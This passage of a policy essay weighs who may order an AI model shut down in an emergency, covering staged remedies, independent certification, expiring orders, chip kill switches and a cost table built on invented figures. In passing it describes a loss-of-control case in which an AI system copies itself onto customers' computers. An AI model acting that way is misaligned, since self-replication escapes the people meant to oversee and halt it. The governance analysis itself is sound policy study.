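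The cases also bear on whether it is worse to overreact or to act too late. The deaths of evacuated patients at Fukushima show that a precaution can kill people. Healy describes Garad Jama, a Minneapolis businessman whose accounts the government froze under the sanctions law after September 11. Jama could not pay rent or buy groceries, and officials took nine months to admit that they lacked evidence. On the other side, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student's column, argues that an AI catastrophe might not become apparent until it is too late to start debating a law.

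Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, worries most about mistaken shutdowns. British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. Maldonado expects some of these customers to turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can recall. Maldonado would therefore require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

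Whether other models can do the same thing is a good test for a jailbreak, because withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody if an attacker can get the same code from another model. It is the wrong test for a loss of control, since a system that is copying itself onto customers' computers is dangerous there even if other models could do the same.

Finally, people disagree about whether officials will give up emergency power. Goitein and Healy cite decades of evidence that presidents often don't. Specialist bodies have a mixed record. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as experience accumulated, but the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days but kept the ability to send another letter. Whether a measure expires automatically seems to matter more than the character of the official.

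One technical proposal would make this problem worse. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data center chips could be designed to stop running unless they receive a message from "the authorities" every minute. A shutdown would be fast and hard to evade. But an official could then shut a company down by not sending the message, and a court would have no order to review.

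### Splitting the decision

If no candidate is good at everything, the law can divide the work. A technical body could certify that the trigger has been met, and an elected official could decide whether to give the order.

Governments already divide nuclear decisions in roughly this way, both in American evacuations and under Japan's revised emergency law.

The elected official in such arrangements needs to be free to refuse, because Thornburgh was right to reject the NRC's advice. But getting a second signature takes time. At Fukushima, the prime minister took about 81 minutes to issue a declaration that the law required immediately.

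Rasser has the most detailed proposal for AI. Congress would create an independent agency to review models for 30 days before release, and would separately create a narrow power to act on the agency's findings. In an acute case, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim. A temporary order could follow, with a written finding due within 30 days. If officials missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the order, and the burden of proof would stay on the government.

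The remedies would also come in steps:

- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what misusers can do, narrower access and more record-keeping
- for a high-risk capability with weak safeguards, temporary restrictions
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order

Rasser thinks 72 hours is realistic because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had run before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak like Amazon's, but an attack like July's would end before a 72-hour review did.

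Critics expect any such agency to fall under the influence of the companies it reviews. Rasser replies that a company already had this kind of influence in June, when a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown with no independent check. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the agency would still need to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

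The agency would also need a shared definition of the "severe risk" it certifies. Maldonado suggests defining it with a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws. This scale would be the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear plant's action levels, though it would cover misuse but not loss of control.

Whether certification should come before an order depends on how accurate the certifier is. In the earlier example of the payments company, a week's shutdown costs $500 million, a failure of the payments system costs $20 billion, and one alarm in ten is real. Suppose the certifier wrongly approves a shutdown for 10 percent of false alarms. The table shows the cost of a hundred alarms, ignoring the time certification takes.

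| Rule | Shutdowns | Real dangers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at every alarm | 100 | 0 | $50 billion |
| Require approval from a certifier that catches 90% of real dangers | 18 | 1 | $29 billion |
| Require approval from a certifier that catches 70% | 16 | 3 | $68 billion |

With these invented figures, a good certifier prevents most of the unnecessary shutdowns and saves $21 billion. Each missed danger costs as much as 40 shutdowns, so a mediocre certifier is worse than having none. The certifier has to catch about 79 percent of real dangers to be worth waiting for. Nobody knows whether a new AI agency could catch that many, and it would have few real emergencies to learn from.

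It would therefore be safer to require certification for extending an order than for starting one. A named duty official could stop part of a service for a day or two on the evidence available. The order would then lapse unless the technical body certified the danger and an elected official signed an extension, which a judge could review. This lets the duty official act quickly while limiting the damage they could do. The emergency agency would use that time to warn hospitals and banks.

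For an order that covers the whole country, the elected official would have to be the president, since the Homeland Security Secretary is an appointee. This brings back the distrust that followed the June letter, but in a milder form. The president could not keep a company's model offline as punishment without a published finding from people the president could not easily fire. The president could still protect a company by refusing to sign, but voters and Congress could at least see the finding.

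An independent body would also be useful when there is nothing to stop. In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN had a run of outages that the administration insisted were unconnected. Giella reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, announced the result of the investigation. Clayton may well have been right, but many people would find the same conclusion easier to believe from an agency that did not answer to the White House.
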